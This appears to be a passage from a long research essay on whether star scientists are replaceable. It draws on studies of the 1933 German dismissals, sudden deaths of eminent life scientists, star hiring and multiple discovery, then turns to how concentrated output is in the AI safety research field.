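In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 the government had dismissed 13.6% of the physicists at German universities, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians. Those dismissed included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars while others lost nobody, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese review of Waldinger's work. Colleagues often didn't know whether someone had a Jewish grandparent, so before 1933 they had probably treated most of the victims like everyone else.

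Waldinger listed every physicist, chemist and mathematician who taught at the 33 German universities and technical universities between 1925 and 1938, and collected their publications and citations. He could then compare scientists whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had lost none.

Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012), the published version of the study, found that losing many colleagues, or very good ones, did not reduce the output of the scientists who stayed. In his 2008 working paper, he also found no effect among people in the same specialty within a department, such as the theoretical physicists. This agrees with Azoulay and colleagues' finding that collaborators at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere.

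In the working paper, however, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it more. Waldinger couldn't test this in mathematics because mathematicians wrote too few joint papers. The effect came entirely from pairs who had published together in the four years before the dismissal. Losing a very good coauthor also reduced the number of papers that scientists wrote without that coauthor, so the loss of joint papers doesn't explain the whole effect. The abstract of the published version mentions only the absence of local effects, so the coauthor figures deserve somewhat less weight.

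These losses are larger than the 8% that Azoulay and colleagues found, even though Waldinger's figures are for average coauthors rather than eminent ones. That could be because the American collaborators had other people to turn to. By the time of the death, they had on average worked with three other eminent scientists. The time since the last joint paper also matters. Most of the American collaborations had long ended, while Waldinger's effect came only from recent ones. Unlike the American stars, most of the dismissed scientists were alive and soon continued their careers abroad, so colleagues in Germany could still read their new papers. But Onozuka notes that joint work between the scientists who had left and those who had stayed almost stopped, and reading someone's papers doesn't seem to replace working with them.

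The dismissals did more harm to students. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed doctoral students in mathematics departments. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality, roughly the step from an average department to one better than five-sixths of the others, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that students of highly cited professors suffered most in their careers.

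An abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the contrast to young researchers' lack of a network outside their own university. An established physicist who lost a colleague could write to one in another city, but a student often had nobody else to ask. Azoulay and colleagues' results fit this explanation in one respect, because the effect of a star's death was smaller for older collaborators and disappeared for those more than 25 years into their careers. A study of faculty peers therefore probably underestimates how much leading scientists help others, and may leave out the people they help most.

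### Hiring and recruitment

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* compares the dismissals with later Allied bomb damage to university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists damaged a department more, and for longer, than losing 10% of its laboratories. According to *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017), Waldinger also found that dismissing stars caused large falls in their departments' output because it hurt the recruitment of other successful scientists. This is compatible with his earlier finding that the remaining professors published as much as before, since they could have worked as well as ever while the department filled its empty posts with weaker people.

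Agrawal and colleagues studied the opposite case, the arrival of a star, in 140 North American groups of evolutionary biologists from 1980 to 2008. They defined a star as someone in the top 10% of the field by citations, and 106 of the groups hired at least one. After the first star arrived, the output of the rest of the group rose by 46%, adjusted for group size. None of this increase came from existing members, whose output changed by −6%, which is not significantly different from zero. But the average quality of the scientists who joined after the star, judged by citations to their earlier papers, rose by 64%.

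The 9% of existing members who had cited the star's work before she came roughly doubled their output, though from a very low level. The output of the others fell by about 16%, which could be chance, or could mean that the star drew money and new posts towards her own subject. At the 25 strongest universities, existing members' output fell by about 46% after a star came, so a star can apparently crowd out colleagues who are already doing well.

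Stars choose where they go, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from deaths. A star might join a department because it is already improving, or because a large gift has paid for her post and several others. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of improvement in the years before a star arrived. They also checked developmental biology at the same universities, which a general increase in funding should have helped too. It didn't improve significantly, while evolutionary biology gained about 40% more. A gift for evolutionary biology alone could still produce this pattern.

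Even if the star did cause the gains, the field as a whole may not benefit, because the better biologists a university attracts are lost to other universities. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that their results look more like redistribution than an overall gain. A department head could be right to pay a great deal for a star even when a funder who cares about the whole field would gain little from the move. The funder would gain only if the newcomers did better work there than they would have done elsewhere, or if the star drew people into the field who would otherwise have worked on something else.

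### How large the effects are

The table compares the main estimates. Small differences between the rows mean little because the studies weight papers differently and Oettl's figures are relative to the death of a scientist who was neither highly productive nor highly helpful.

| Event | Whose output | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent life scientist dies suddenly | Faculty coauthors, all papers | −8% | Azoulay and colleagues |
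| Same | Faculty coauthors, papers without the star | −5% | Azoulay and colleagues |
| Same | Coauthors with the most similar topics, all papers | −17% | Azoulay and colleagues |
| Productive and helpful immunologist dies | Coauthors, papers without the person who died | −16% | Oettl |
| Helpful but less productive immunologist dies | Same | −14% | Oettl |
| Productive but less helpful immunologist dies | Same | +8%, not significant | Oettl |
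| Government dismisses an average coauthor | Physicists who stayed | −12.5% | Waldinger |
| Same | Chemists who stayed | −16.5% | Waldinger |
| Government dismisses department colleagues | Scientists who stayed | No effect found | Waldinger |
| Star joins a department | Members already there | −6%, not significant | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Same | Whole department without the star | +46% | Agrawal and colleagues |

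A fall of 5% to 8% is small for any one collaborator. The collaborators in Azoulay and colleagues' study had published an average of 88 papers over 24 years, or about 3.7 a year, so losing 5% to 8% means one fewer paper every three to five years.

But each star had 47 such collaborators. Together they published about 170 papers a year, counting a paper once for each collaborator who wrote it, so they lost between 9 and 14 a year. The star published 140 papers over a career of about 30 years, or between four and five a year. Their combined loss was therefore two to three times her own output. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors would shrink both the loss and her output by about the same factor if the star and her collaborators worked in teams of similar size.

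This estimate is rough. The 5% figure is safer to compare with the star's own output because it excludes papers written with her, while the 8% figure would count those joint papers twice. The margin of error on the 5% figure implies a combined loss of between one and about 16 papers a year. The comparison also counts a star's paper as equal to a collaborator's, although hers probably appeared in better journals and attracted more citations. Still, the central estimate implies that someone who counted only a star's own papers could miss more than half of the output lost when she died.

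The calculation counts only her collaborators, so it doesn't show that she is irreplaceable to the field. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that when one circle of researchers shrinks after a death, another may slowly grow to take its place. Any papers by newcomers to the subject would offset part of the loss.

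## Whether other researchers fill the gap

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines whether newcomers take up a star scientist's subject after the star dies. It follows the subjects of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck, who thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

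### What happens to the star's subjects

Azoulay and his coauthors defined subfields using the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database. The feature matches papers by their keywords, titles and abstracts. The researchers avoided citations and coauthorship because a star's death could change both. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper on which a star was last author in the five years before the death, they collected the related papers and treated them as one subfield. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in that period, so he had 12 subfields. One started from a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, for which PubMed returned 72 related articles.

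The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. Azoulay and colleagues compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by 5,809 eminent scientists who had not died. Each comparison paper had appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations and a last author of similar age. They used difference-in-differences, as in *Superstar Extinction*, but counted papers per subfield each year rather than per person. They left out the stars' own papers and split the rest by whether any author had ever written a paper with the star.

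| Authors | Change in papers | 95% confidence interval | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators of the star | −20.7% | −29% to −11% | −23% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +3% to +15% | +12% |
| Total | +5.2% | −1% to +11% | +5% |

The intervals come from the published standard errors. The total could be zero, so the evidence that a subfield grows after its star dies is weak, though there is stronger evidence that it doesn't shrink much.

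An 8.6% rise in papers by non-collaborators can outweigh a 20.7% fall in papers by collaborators because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers before the death. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, collaborators would go from 11 papers to about 9, and everyone else from 89 to about 97. Both changes grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by non-collaborators fully made up for the missing ones. Nothing similar had happened in the years before the death. The main results also held for sudden and expected deaths separately, which is reassuring because a star who knows she is dying could arrange her own succession.

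These rises are relative to the comparison subfields. On average, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death (or the matching date for a living star) and then declined, but it declined more slowly in subfields that had lost a star. The newcomers therefore slowed the decline of existing topics rather than starting a boom.

Two features of the counting matter for premise 4. First, Azoulay and his coauthors could identify only collaborators who belonged to an American medical school or had an NIH grant, so a former coauthor at a German university who had no NIH grant would count as a stranger. If these miscounted collaborators also published less after the death, true strangers increased their output by somewhat more than 8.6%.

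Leaving out the star's own papers has the opposite effect, because they are part of the gap. If everyone else in a subfield writes 100 papers a year, the estimated gain is about five a year. That replaces her output only if she wrote at most five papers a year in that subfield.

### Who the newcomers are

Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the growth in the star's subfield came from authors with little or no previous work there, rather than from the star's rivals, who already knew the subject and were the obvious people to take over. Most of these outsiders were established scientists who had been working on something else. The study identified them by calculating what share of each author's earlier publications belonged to the subfield.

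Their papers were also unusually successful. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the bottom quarter of all biomedical papers by citations did not change significantly. The number between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose by 13%, between the 95th and 99th by 26%, and in the top 1% by 38%. The last estimate has a wide margin of error (17% to 61%), but the increase was larger at each step up the ranking.

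The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions and brought in ideas from outside. All the growth came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield, and the number of these papers rose by 14%. Papers that relied mainly on recent references increased, but those that relied on older ones did not. Azoulay and his coauthors think the newcomers succeeded by applying new ideas from one area to established problems in another. They also checked whether these papers made earlier work obsolete and found no sign of radical disruption.

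Two other explanations could account for some of the high citations. Moving into an unfamiliar subject takes effort, so scientists with only an ordinary idea may not bother, and those who do move are a selected group. A paper that connects two subjects also has two sets of potential readers, so it would collect more citations than an equally good paper with one. Both explanations make it harder to conclude that the newcomers did better science than the star's circle, though neither means that their work was poor.

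### What had kept them out

Few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers, so blocking can't explain why outsiders with good ideas would have waited until a star died. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had served on NIH review panels, and another three had edited journals. Leaving out these six hardly changed the result.

The stars' reputations alone may have kept outsiders away, without anyone rejecting a paper or a grant. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% for less-cited stars. The contrast is sharper when the stars are divided by grant money, with a rise of 18% for the better-funded stars and 1% for the others. Azoulay and his coauthors suggest that outsiders see little point in challenging a dominant figure. A scientist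 with a new approach to a star's problem may expect the star's circle to dismiss it, and so work on something else.

Close collaborators seem to be able to deter outsiders even after the star has gone. Azoulay and his coauthors looked at this among the more highly cited stars and measured how tightly knit each subfield was in three ways. Entry was lower in the more tightly knit half each time:

- When they measured how closely the papers resembled one another in subject, non-collaborators' papers rose by 7% in the tighter half and 22% in the looser half.
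- When they measured how often papers cited others in the same subfield, the figures were 10% and 17%.
- When they measured how often coauthors also wrote with one another's coauthors, the figures were 7% and 14%.

They call this evidence tentative because the differences were not statistically significant, though all three point the same way. Newcomers also published 14% more where few of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but no more than before where many had. All of these are correlations, because although a death is close to random, tightly knit subfields may differ from loose ones in other ways, such as having fewer open problems.

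Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, describe how something similar can happen without a star. As researchers come to share methods and standards, they trust one another's results more but become less likely to try anything else. Their example is early artificial intelligence research, where the first successes of programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. This history is plausible, but it doesn't test their explanation. They also point out that neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then, so it isn't clear how much the neglect slowed progress.

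### People and topics

*Superstar Extinction* found that collaborators publish less for years after a star's death, while the later study found that work on the star's subjects continues. Both can be true because the first study follows people and the second follows topics. Collaborators' total output fell by about 8%, and their output in the star's narrow subfields fell by about 21%. The two samples differ, but some collaborators probably moved to other subjects as well as publishing less.

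Azoulay and his coauthors found that the newcomers' total number of papers and grants did not change, so their papers on the star's subject replaced papers they would have written on other subjects. Suppose newcomers write ten more papers a year in a star's subfield, and her collaborators write four fewer. The net gain of six might make up for the star's own missing papers in the subfield. But the newcomers write ten fewer papers on other subjects, so science as a whole loses the collaborators' four papers and the star's own.

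Premise 4 is therefore better supported for science as a whole than for a single topic. If a funder wants research on one disease to continue, the evidence suggests that it will. If she wants as much biomedical research as possible, the star's death is still a loss, and the newcomers only move it to the subjects they would otherwise have worked on. This comparison could change if the newcomers' papers on the star's subject are better than the ones they gave up, but nobody has measured the quality of those.

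Azoulay and colleagues wrote in a 2018 draft that science seemed quite unlikely to be better off without its stars, given what the stars had achieved. They claimed instead that stars keep their dominant position "a bit too long". The newcomers were disproportionately likely to become stars later. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for the older ones.

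Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to other sciences. Most biomedical researchers work in small, nearly independent subfields with medium-sized laboratories. In fields that depend on expensive equipment, such as particle physics, whoever controls the equipment will probably choose an insider as successor. Outsiders may find it easier to enter fields where people work alone or in tiny groups, such as pure mathematics. The pattern may also be different in companies, where the market influences which problems people choose. They decline to draw policy conclusions for these reasons, and because keeping outsiders away could be useful when a field is just beginning, since a small group with shared assumptions can build on its own results. AI safety may be such a field.

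### Discoveries made more than once

The newcomers mostly cite work from outside the star's subfield, so they are probably not writing the papers she would have written. Researchers can therefore keep publishing on a subject without making a particular discovery. Premise 4 also depends on whether someone else would have made the same discovery.

Merton, who described the Matthew effect, thought that other researchers would usually fill the gap. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples". The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them in 1922. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. Merton argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge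 and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he claimed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. On that view, a star researcher contributes little, because someone else would have made the same discoveries.

Merton collected 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later spent a decade collecting 1,434. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to find multiples automatically in a database of over 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the work it cites:

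D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. If 300 later papers cite only the paper, 50 cite both, and 350 cite only its references, D is (300 − 50)/700, or about 0.36. Most papers have a D close to zero. Li and her coauthors argue that a paper with a high D has mainly displaced its own most-cited reference, as the light bulb displaced the candle. They count two papers that displace the same reference as a multiple.

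Li and colleagues applied this to 12,564 papers with a D above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. One suggested pair is Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof in the 1930s. Another is the two 1953 papers, by James Watson and Francis Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, that proposed a double helix for DNA in place of Linus Pauling's triple helix. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable because more than one researcher or team arrives at them.

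The method is a lenient test of that claim because two different inventions can displace the same predecessor, as a gas lamp and a light bulb could both displace the candle. The papers may also not be independent. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data, so their case doesn't show that they would have found the structure of DNA without her.

Merton's model implied that the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if finders arrived at random and every discovery were equally likely to attract them. Li and her coauthors found a long tail instead, and found it again in Merton's list, Simonton's list and a set of 880 multiple discoveries from a database of protein structures. Some discoveries have many more finders than chance would produce, so the ease of replacing a discoverer probably varies a great deal from one discovery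 to the next.

### How often a second discoverer exists

Lists of discoveries that several people made independently show that this happens but not how often, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. To estimate the rate, you have to start with all discoveries of a given kind. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, part of a running review of research on innovation, collects several attempts to do this.

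In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists. He found that 63% had at some point seen somebody else publish their result first, and 1.2% had already seen it happen to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of this happening over a whole project is about 2.5%. Hill and Stein got a similar figure for structural biology, where researchers deposit each protein structure in a shared database before they publish it. The deposits stay confidential until publication, so it is possible to see afterwards which teams had been working on the same protein. More than one team had worked on 2.9% of the proteins. Formal disputes over who had invented something first were far rarer, at about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

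Clancy uses these figures to estimate the chance that nobody would replace a missing discoverer. If the chance that someone else publishes a given result is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%. If a typical project takes two years instead of one, the yearly chance halves and the figure rises to 74% to 82%. On these estimates, nobody else would publish the results of most ordinary papers within 20 years.

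Important results are different, because more people look for them. Proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for those that one team had solved. The group of proteins with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance that someone makes an important discovery is 10% each year, a figure Clancy chose only as an illustration, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 12%.

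The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but it could rise as knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. Periods when scientists could not read one another's work provide a rough check. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the First World War cut citations to enemy countries' papers by 85%, and that the two sides' research topics drifted apart each year until the war ended. If most discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept finding much the same things. American and Soviet mathematicians also developed separate specialities during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he turned to a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. These cases show that able people can miss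 something for decades. But it is unclear how many of the missed discoveries were important, and Clancy notes that the overall quality of mathematics did not obviously change after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Clancy concludes that the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. When a problem is obviously important, many people work on it, so whoever solves it first is replaceable. If premise 4 is true of a star researcher, she is more likely to have seen the importance of a neglected question than to have won a race to answer a famous one. We can't use citation counts to distinguish between these two kinds of researcher.

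### Contribution as time saved

Two discoveries counted as the same may differ in date or quality. Merton's multiples include cases where a scientist unknowingly repeated what someone else had found years earlier. In such cases, the first discoverer's counterfactual contribution is the extra years of having the result, and the value of those years depends on how long the result stays useful.

If a result is worth v for each year in which people can use it, stays useful for T years after a researcher finds it, and would have come D years later without her in an equally good form, her contribution is

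v × min(D, T).

Suppose a result is worth v per year for T years, and without the researcher who found it, someone else would have found it D years later. Her share of its total value, v × T, is D/T, or all of it if D is larger than T. If the result would have come three years later without her, those three years can be a small or a large share, depending on T.

| Years the result stays useful | Years of use without her | Her share of its value |
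|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 5% |
| 10 | 7 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |

In an open-ended science, where a result may stay useful for generations, the first row is typical and losing the discoverer matters little. The lower rows apply when there is a deadline. Someone who expects AI systems to become dangerous within four years, and thinks a safety method is only useful before then, should count a three-year head start as three-quarters of the method's value.

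Some results are useful only if they are ready by a particular date. Suppose engineers need an estimate of the largest possible flood before they decide the height of a dam, and gain nothing from having it earlier. A three-year delay does no harm if the estimate would have been ready five years before the decision, but makes it too late if it would have been ready only one year before. A researcher's head start on such work therefore matters only if other researchers would have missed the deadline.

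If the chance that someone else finds a result is 10% a year, the chance that nobody does within five years is 59%. At a rediscovery rate of 2.5% a year, it is 88%. So even on a popular problem, if someone finds the solution five years before a deadline, probably nobody else would have found it in time, though someone very likely would have within 20 years. These figures assume that rivals keep working at their usual pace. If the deadline draws more people to the problem, the chance that someone else solves it in time goes up.

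Whoever makes a star's discovery in her place also spends time on it that could have gone to other work. The newcomers whose total output stayed the same after a star's death wrote fewer papers on their old subjects. An estimate of a star's contribution should include what her rivals do with the time she saves them by publishing first, which may be worth more than having her own result sooner.

Differences in quality matter most for results that stay useful for a long time, because a delay of a few years takes away only a small share of their value. Suppose the rival's version is three years late and 10% less useful, and nobody improves on it. For a result that lasts 60 years, the delay removes 3 years of use and the lower quality removes the equivalent of another 5.7, so the first discoverer's share rises from 5% to about 15%. For a result that is useful for only four years, the lower quality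 adds just 0.1 years to the 3 lost to the delay.

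## How concentrated AI safety research is

Premise 5 is that the other premises hold in AI safety. Premise 1 should be the easiest to check, since that only requires counting who wrote what. But nobody seems to have published the share of output that comes from the top AI safety researchers, or a Lotka exponent for the field. There are headcounts, a study of conference papers and a 2022 analysis of writing about alignment. These suggest that output is uneven, as it is everywhere, but they don't show how uneven.

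### The size of the field

The most recent headcount of people working on AI safety, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, where two half-time people count as one. About 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in a similar count in 2022. The 2025 figures add up estimates of AI safety staff at 68 active technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, based on the organisations' websites.

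These numbers are rough. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, 10 technical staff, but a researcher there said it had about 18. The same researcher pointed out that the list missed Chinese institutes and people who work on safety without calling it that. The list gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff, while Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, names 17 people there just as examples. The list also overcounts in places. It includes one organisation twice and gives 25 people to a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the risks of advanced AI.

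The total depends even more on what counts as safety work. Arb Research estimates that over 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" do iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Most of them work in the company teams that refine a model after its initial training. Including them all could nearly double the technical total. Arb Research estimates that dedicated safety teams are much smaller, with less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies and less than 1% at one of them.

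Staff are fairly concentrated by organisation. The ten largest technical organisations on the 2025 list, 15% of the total, employ just under half of the people. This doesn't show whether a few people within organisations do most of the work.

The field is far larger under broader definitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. That includes work on subjects such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which few people in the headcount would work on.

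### Who writes the papers and posts

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers the most authors. It started from 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. A keyword search followed by a language model picked out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 people. Of these people, 78% had only one paper, close to the 81% that Ahmad and colleagues found for AI research in general.

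The study doesn't report how many papers the most prolific authors wrote, so nobody can calculate their share of all papers from it. The proportion of authors with one paper is a poor substitute, because two fields with the same proportion could differ greatly in how much their most prolific authors publish.

In the study, the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. This figure measures how much they connect the two communities, not their share of research output. When the study shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 53% of the chains. A network with a few very well-connected people will produce a similar figure regardless of how the two communities relate to each other.

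*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to giving a distribution of output. It analysed 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a curated web forum for alignment research, and 707 preprints. Most researchers wrote fewer than five of the forum articles, and six wrote more than 60. The number of articles grew from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. An earlier bibliometric study, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), found a significant increase in research since 2015.

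Kirchner and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and listed the five most frequent authors in each group with their article counts. Adding up those counts gives a rough ceiling on the share of each group's articles that its top five wrote, because an article by two of the five counts twice.

| Group | Articles | Articles credited to the top five authors | Share of the group, at most |
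|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (concepts and formal theory) | 988 | 444 | 45% |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | 163 | 29% |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | 670 | 165 | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | 70 | 18% |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 75 | 13% |

The groups add up to 3,201 articles, about 350 more than the paper's count for its two sources, so the percentages are approximate. But this discrepancy is too small to explain the difference between the first row and the last. A few people wrote a large part of the theoretical work, while many more shared the work on language models.

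Some of the difference probably comes from how people publish. Theoretical work tends to appear on the forum, where a short note counts as an article, and applied work as preprints, which take longer to write. The forum didn't let all its users list co-authors until 2019, so some joint posts credit only one person. The field began with alignment foundations, so the leading authors in that area have had the most time to accumulate articles. These effects would make theory look more concentrated even if the work itself were spread as evenly as the work on language models.

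The result also depends on which papers are counted. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their preprints dropped off after 2019 and suspected that they had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to find more. It added 4,621 preprints, more than six times as many as they already had. One author appears in the top five of four of the groups, with 239 articles across those groups, or about 7% of the original total. If that author wrote none of the added preprints, the share falls to about 3%. The right figure is probably in between. The classifier's AUC was only 0.75 at telling alignment preprints from the other AI papers they cite, so many of the added preprints were probably not about alignment.

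An informal fit of Lotka's law to Alignment Forum posts gave an exponent of 2.3, which would put the forum between Lotka's physicists and the dentistry papers in the earlier table. The fit used six months of posts from 2022 by about 80 people, one of whom was an obvious outlier. Six months is also too short to show how output differs over a career.

The number of technical staff has roughly doubled since 2022, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis. Arb Research's review, which sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas, would be a poor basis for doing so. It gives only "some names" for each agenda, and its *Methodology* page says that a researcher's omission is not strong evidence against their relevance. The compilers searched for relevant keywords and also collected every paper by about 120 researchers they already knew of, so a count based on their collection would tend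 to make those 120 people look prolific.

The same page describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based" than the previous year's and more about types of solution. This could mean that the field has come to depend less on individual leaders, or only that the compilers sorted the same work differently, since they were describing changes in their own classification.

### What a count would miss

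Even a current and careful count would miss much of the field's work, including what companies don't publish. Arb Research used only public information and says its picture is therefore off by an unknown amount. Some of the work companies do publish doesn't credit individuals. The review attributes several documents to a team, such as Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, and notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work appears in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. An employee who finds a dangerous flaw before a model's release and gets it fixed may have done the most useful safety work of the year without adding to any publication count.

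The opposite problem arises with papers that have dozens of authors, and some preprints in Kirchner and colleagues' collection have more than 60. As with the Higgs boson paper, neither full nor fractional counting shows whether three of the 60 did most of the work. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that some of these long lists may include people who hadn't earned authorship.

Forum posts make up about three-quarters of the articles that Kirchner and colleagues analysed, and about half of the alignment researchers who answered a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. *Mind the Gap* counts only conference proceedings, so it omits even a forum post that started a whole line of research. Kirchner and colleagues count such a post once, the same as one that nobody read. Some ideas circulate only in shared documents and private chat groups, which Arb Research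 also left out.

Mentoring may be the largest omission. If the headcounts are about right, at least half of the people now doing technical AI safety research have joined since 2022. Many probably learned the work from someone already in the field, who may not be listed as an author on their papers. Nobody has studied the effects of such help in AI safety as Oettl did in immunology, so the share of newcomers' output that depends on a few good supervisors is unknown.

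These omissions can bias a count in opposite directions. If a few people do most of the mentoring, leaving it out would make the field look less dependent on them than it is. Leaving out unpublished company work could make the field look more dependent on a few people than it is, if hundreds of employees contribute to that work without being listed as authors.

### What people in the field believe

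Some people in the field are still confident that a few individuals matter most, largely because of their own experience of who has had good ideas. Ngo wrote in late 2025 that he didn't use to believe in heavy-tailed impact. He had assumed that the early rationalists, an online community that worried about AI well before most academics did, were just lucky to be closer to the truth. He came to think that people can be "good not just lucky", and lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people in the hope that some would turn out well.

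He also claimed that the best thinkers on AI safety are still disproportionately those who were there very early. His second claim was that people who need a softened message, or the reassurance of seeing others join, can seldom think clearly about the subject. But he said that he had needed a lot of that reassurance himself, and that he had improved through contact with exceptional people, which he put down to luck. His own career is therefore a counterexample to the second claim, although he doubted that others could easily repeat it.

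In the discussion that followed, Ngo divided the field into four waves of entrants, the last of which arrived in the past five years or so. He found that his most insightful conversations tended to be with people from the beginning, but warned that his picture rested on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources". He suggested that this could be because the early culture of blogging developed people's thinking in a way that is hard to repeat, or because the growing role of effective altruism changed who joined. He also thought that founders may always look brilliant to people who work within the framework they created. If so, the early entrants' apparent superiority is weak evidence of greater ability.

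Another commenter guessed that the field now filters out people with original views, or that money and social pressure push them towards mainstream ones. Either would also make the early entrants stand out, but talented newcomers would exist and the field would be wasting them.

Other replies doubted that being early was a sign of ability. One commenter knew of about a dozen people who had attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 and now worked full-time on AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. If people joined because their friends had, joining early is better evidence of whom they knew than of how well they reasoned. The commenter acknowledged that this might be less true of people who joined before 2017.

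A different reply suggested that the early entrants shared a disposition. It said that people who took AI risk seriously early on also tended to take COVID-19 seriously in February 2020. They may be good at not assuming that things will go on as usual, or they may just be habitual pessimists, who would notice every real danger early but also worry about many that never arrive.

Even if early entrants are better on average, most of the best people could still be later entrants. Suppose 30 people joined early and three of them are outstanding, while 550 joined later and 11 of them (2%) are outstanding. An early entrant is then five times as likely to be outstanding as a later one, but 11 of the 14 outstanding people came later. People probably also overestimate the early entrants' advantage, because most of those who contributed little have left and few people remember them.

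Ngo's view also conflicts with the simplest model of how a field grows. If Lotka's law holds with a fixed exponent, doubling the number of authors doubles the number at every level of output, so the number of top researchers grows in proportion to the field. Recruiting widely would then be a reasonable way to find them. Ngo must think that additional recruits come from a weaker distribution than the people who joined without being persuaded, or that attracting them takes too many resources. Someone could test the first claim by asking independent judges to rate work from both groups without knowing who wrote it, then comparing what proportion of each group did highly rated work.

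One commenter agreed with Ngo that a few people produce a wildly disproportionate share of the progress on hard problems, but disagreed with his strategy and argued for explaining those problems to a wide audience. Identifying the best people takes a lot of resources and is error-prone, the commenter reasoned, so someone very good may never hear the arguments if recruiters approach only people they have already identified. The commenter added that spreading ideas can take few resources, and that competent people who lack confidence are easily put off by misinformed people and would benefit if accurate explanations were more common.

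The same commenter's experience could also support Ngo. In 2022 and 2023 they ran about eight retreats for some 60 people, and got a good idea of how well at least half understood the central concepts of alignment. Only two met the commenter's standard. That may mean few people are suited to the work, or that a retreat is too short to teach it. The result also depends on the commenter's standard, which other researchers might not accept.

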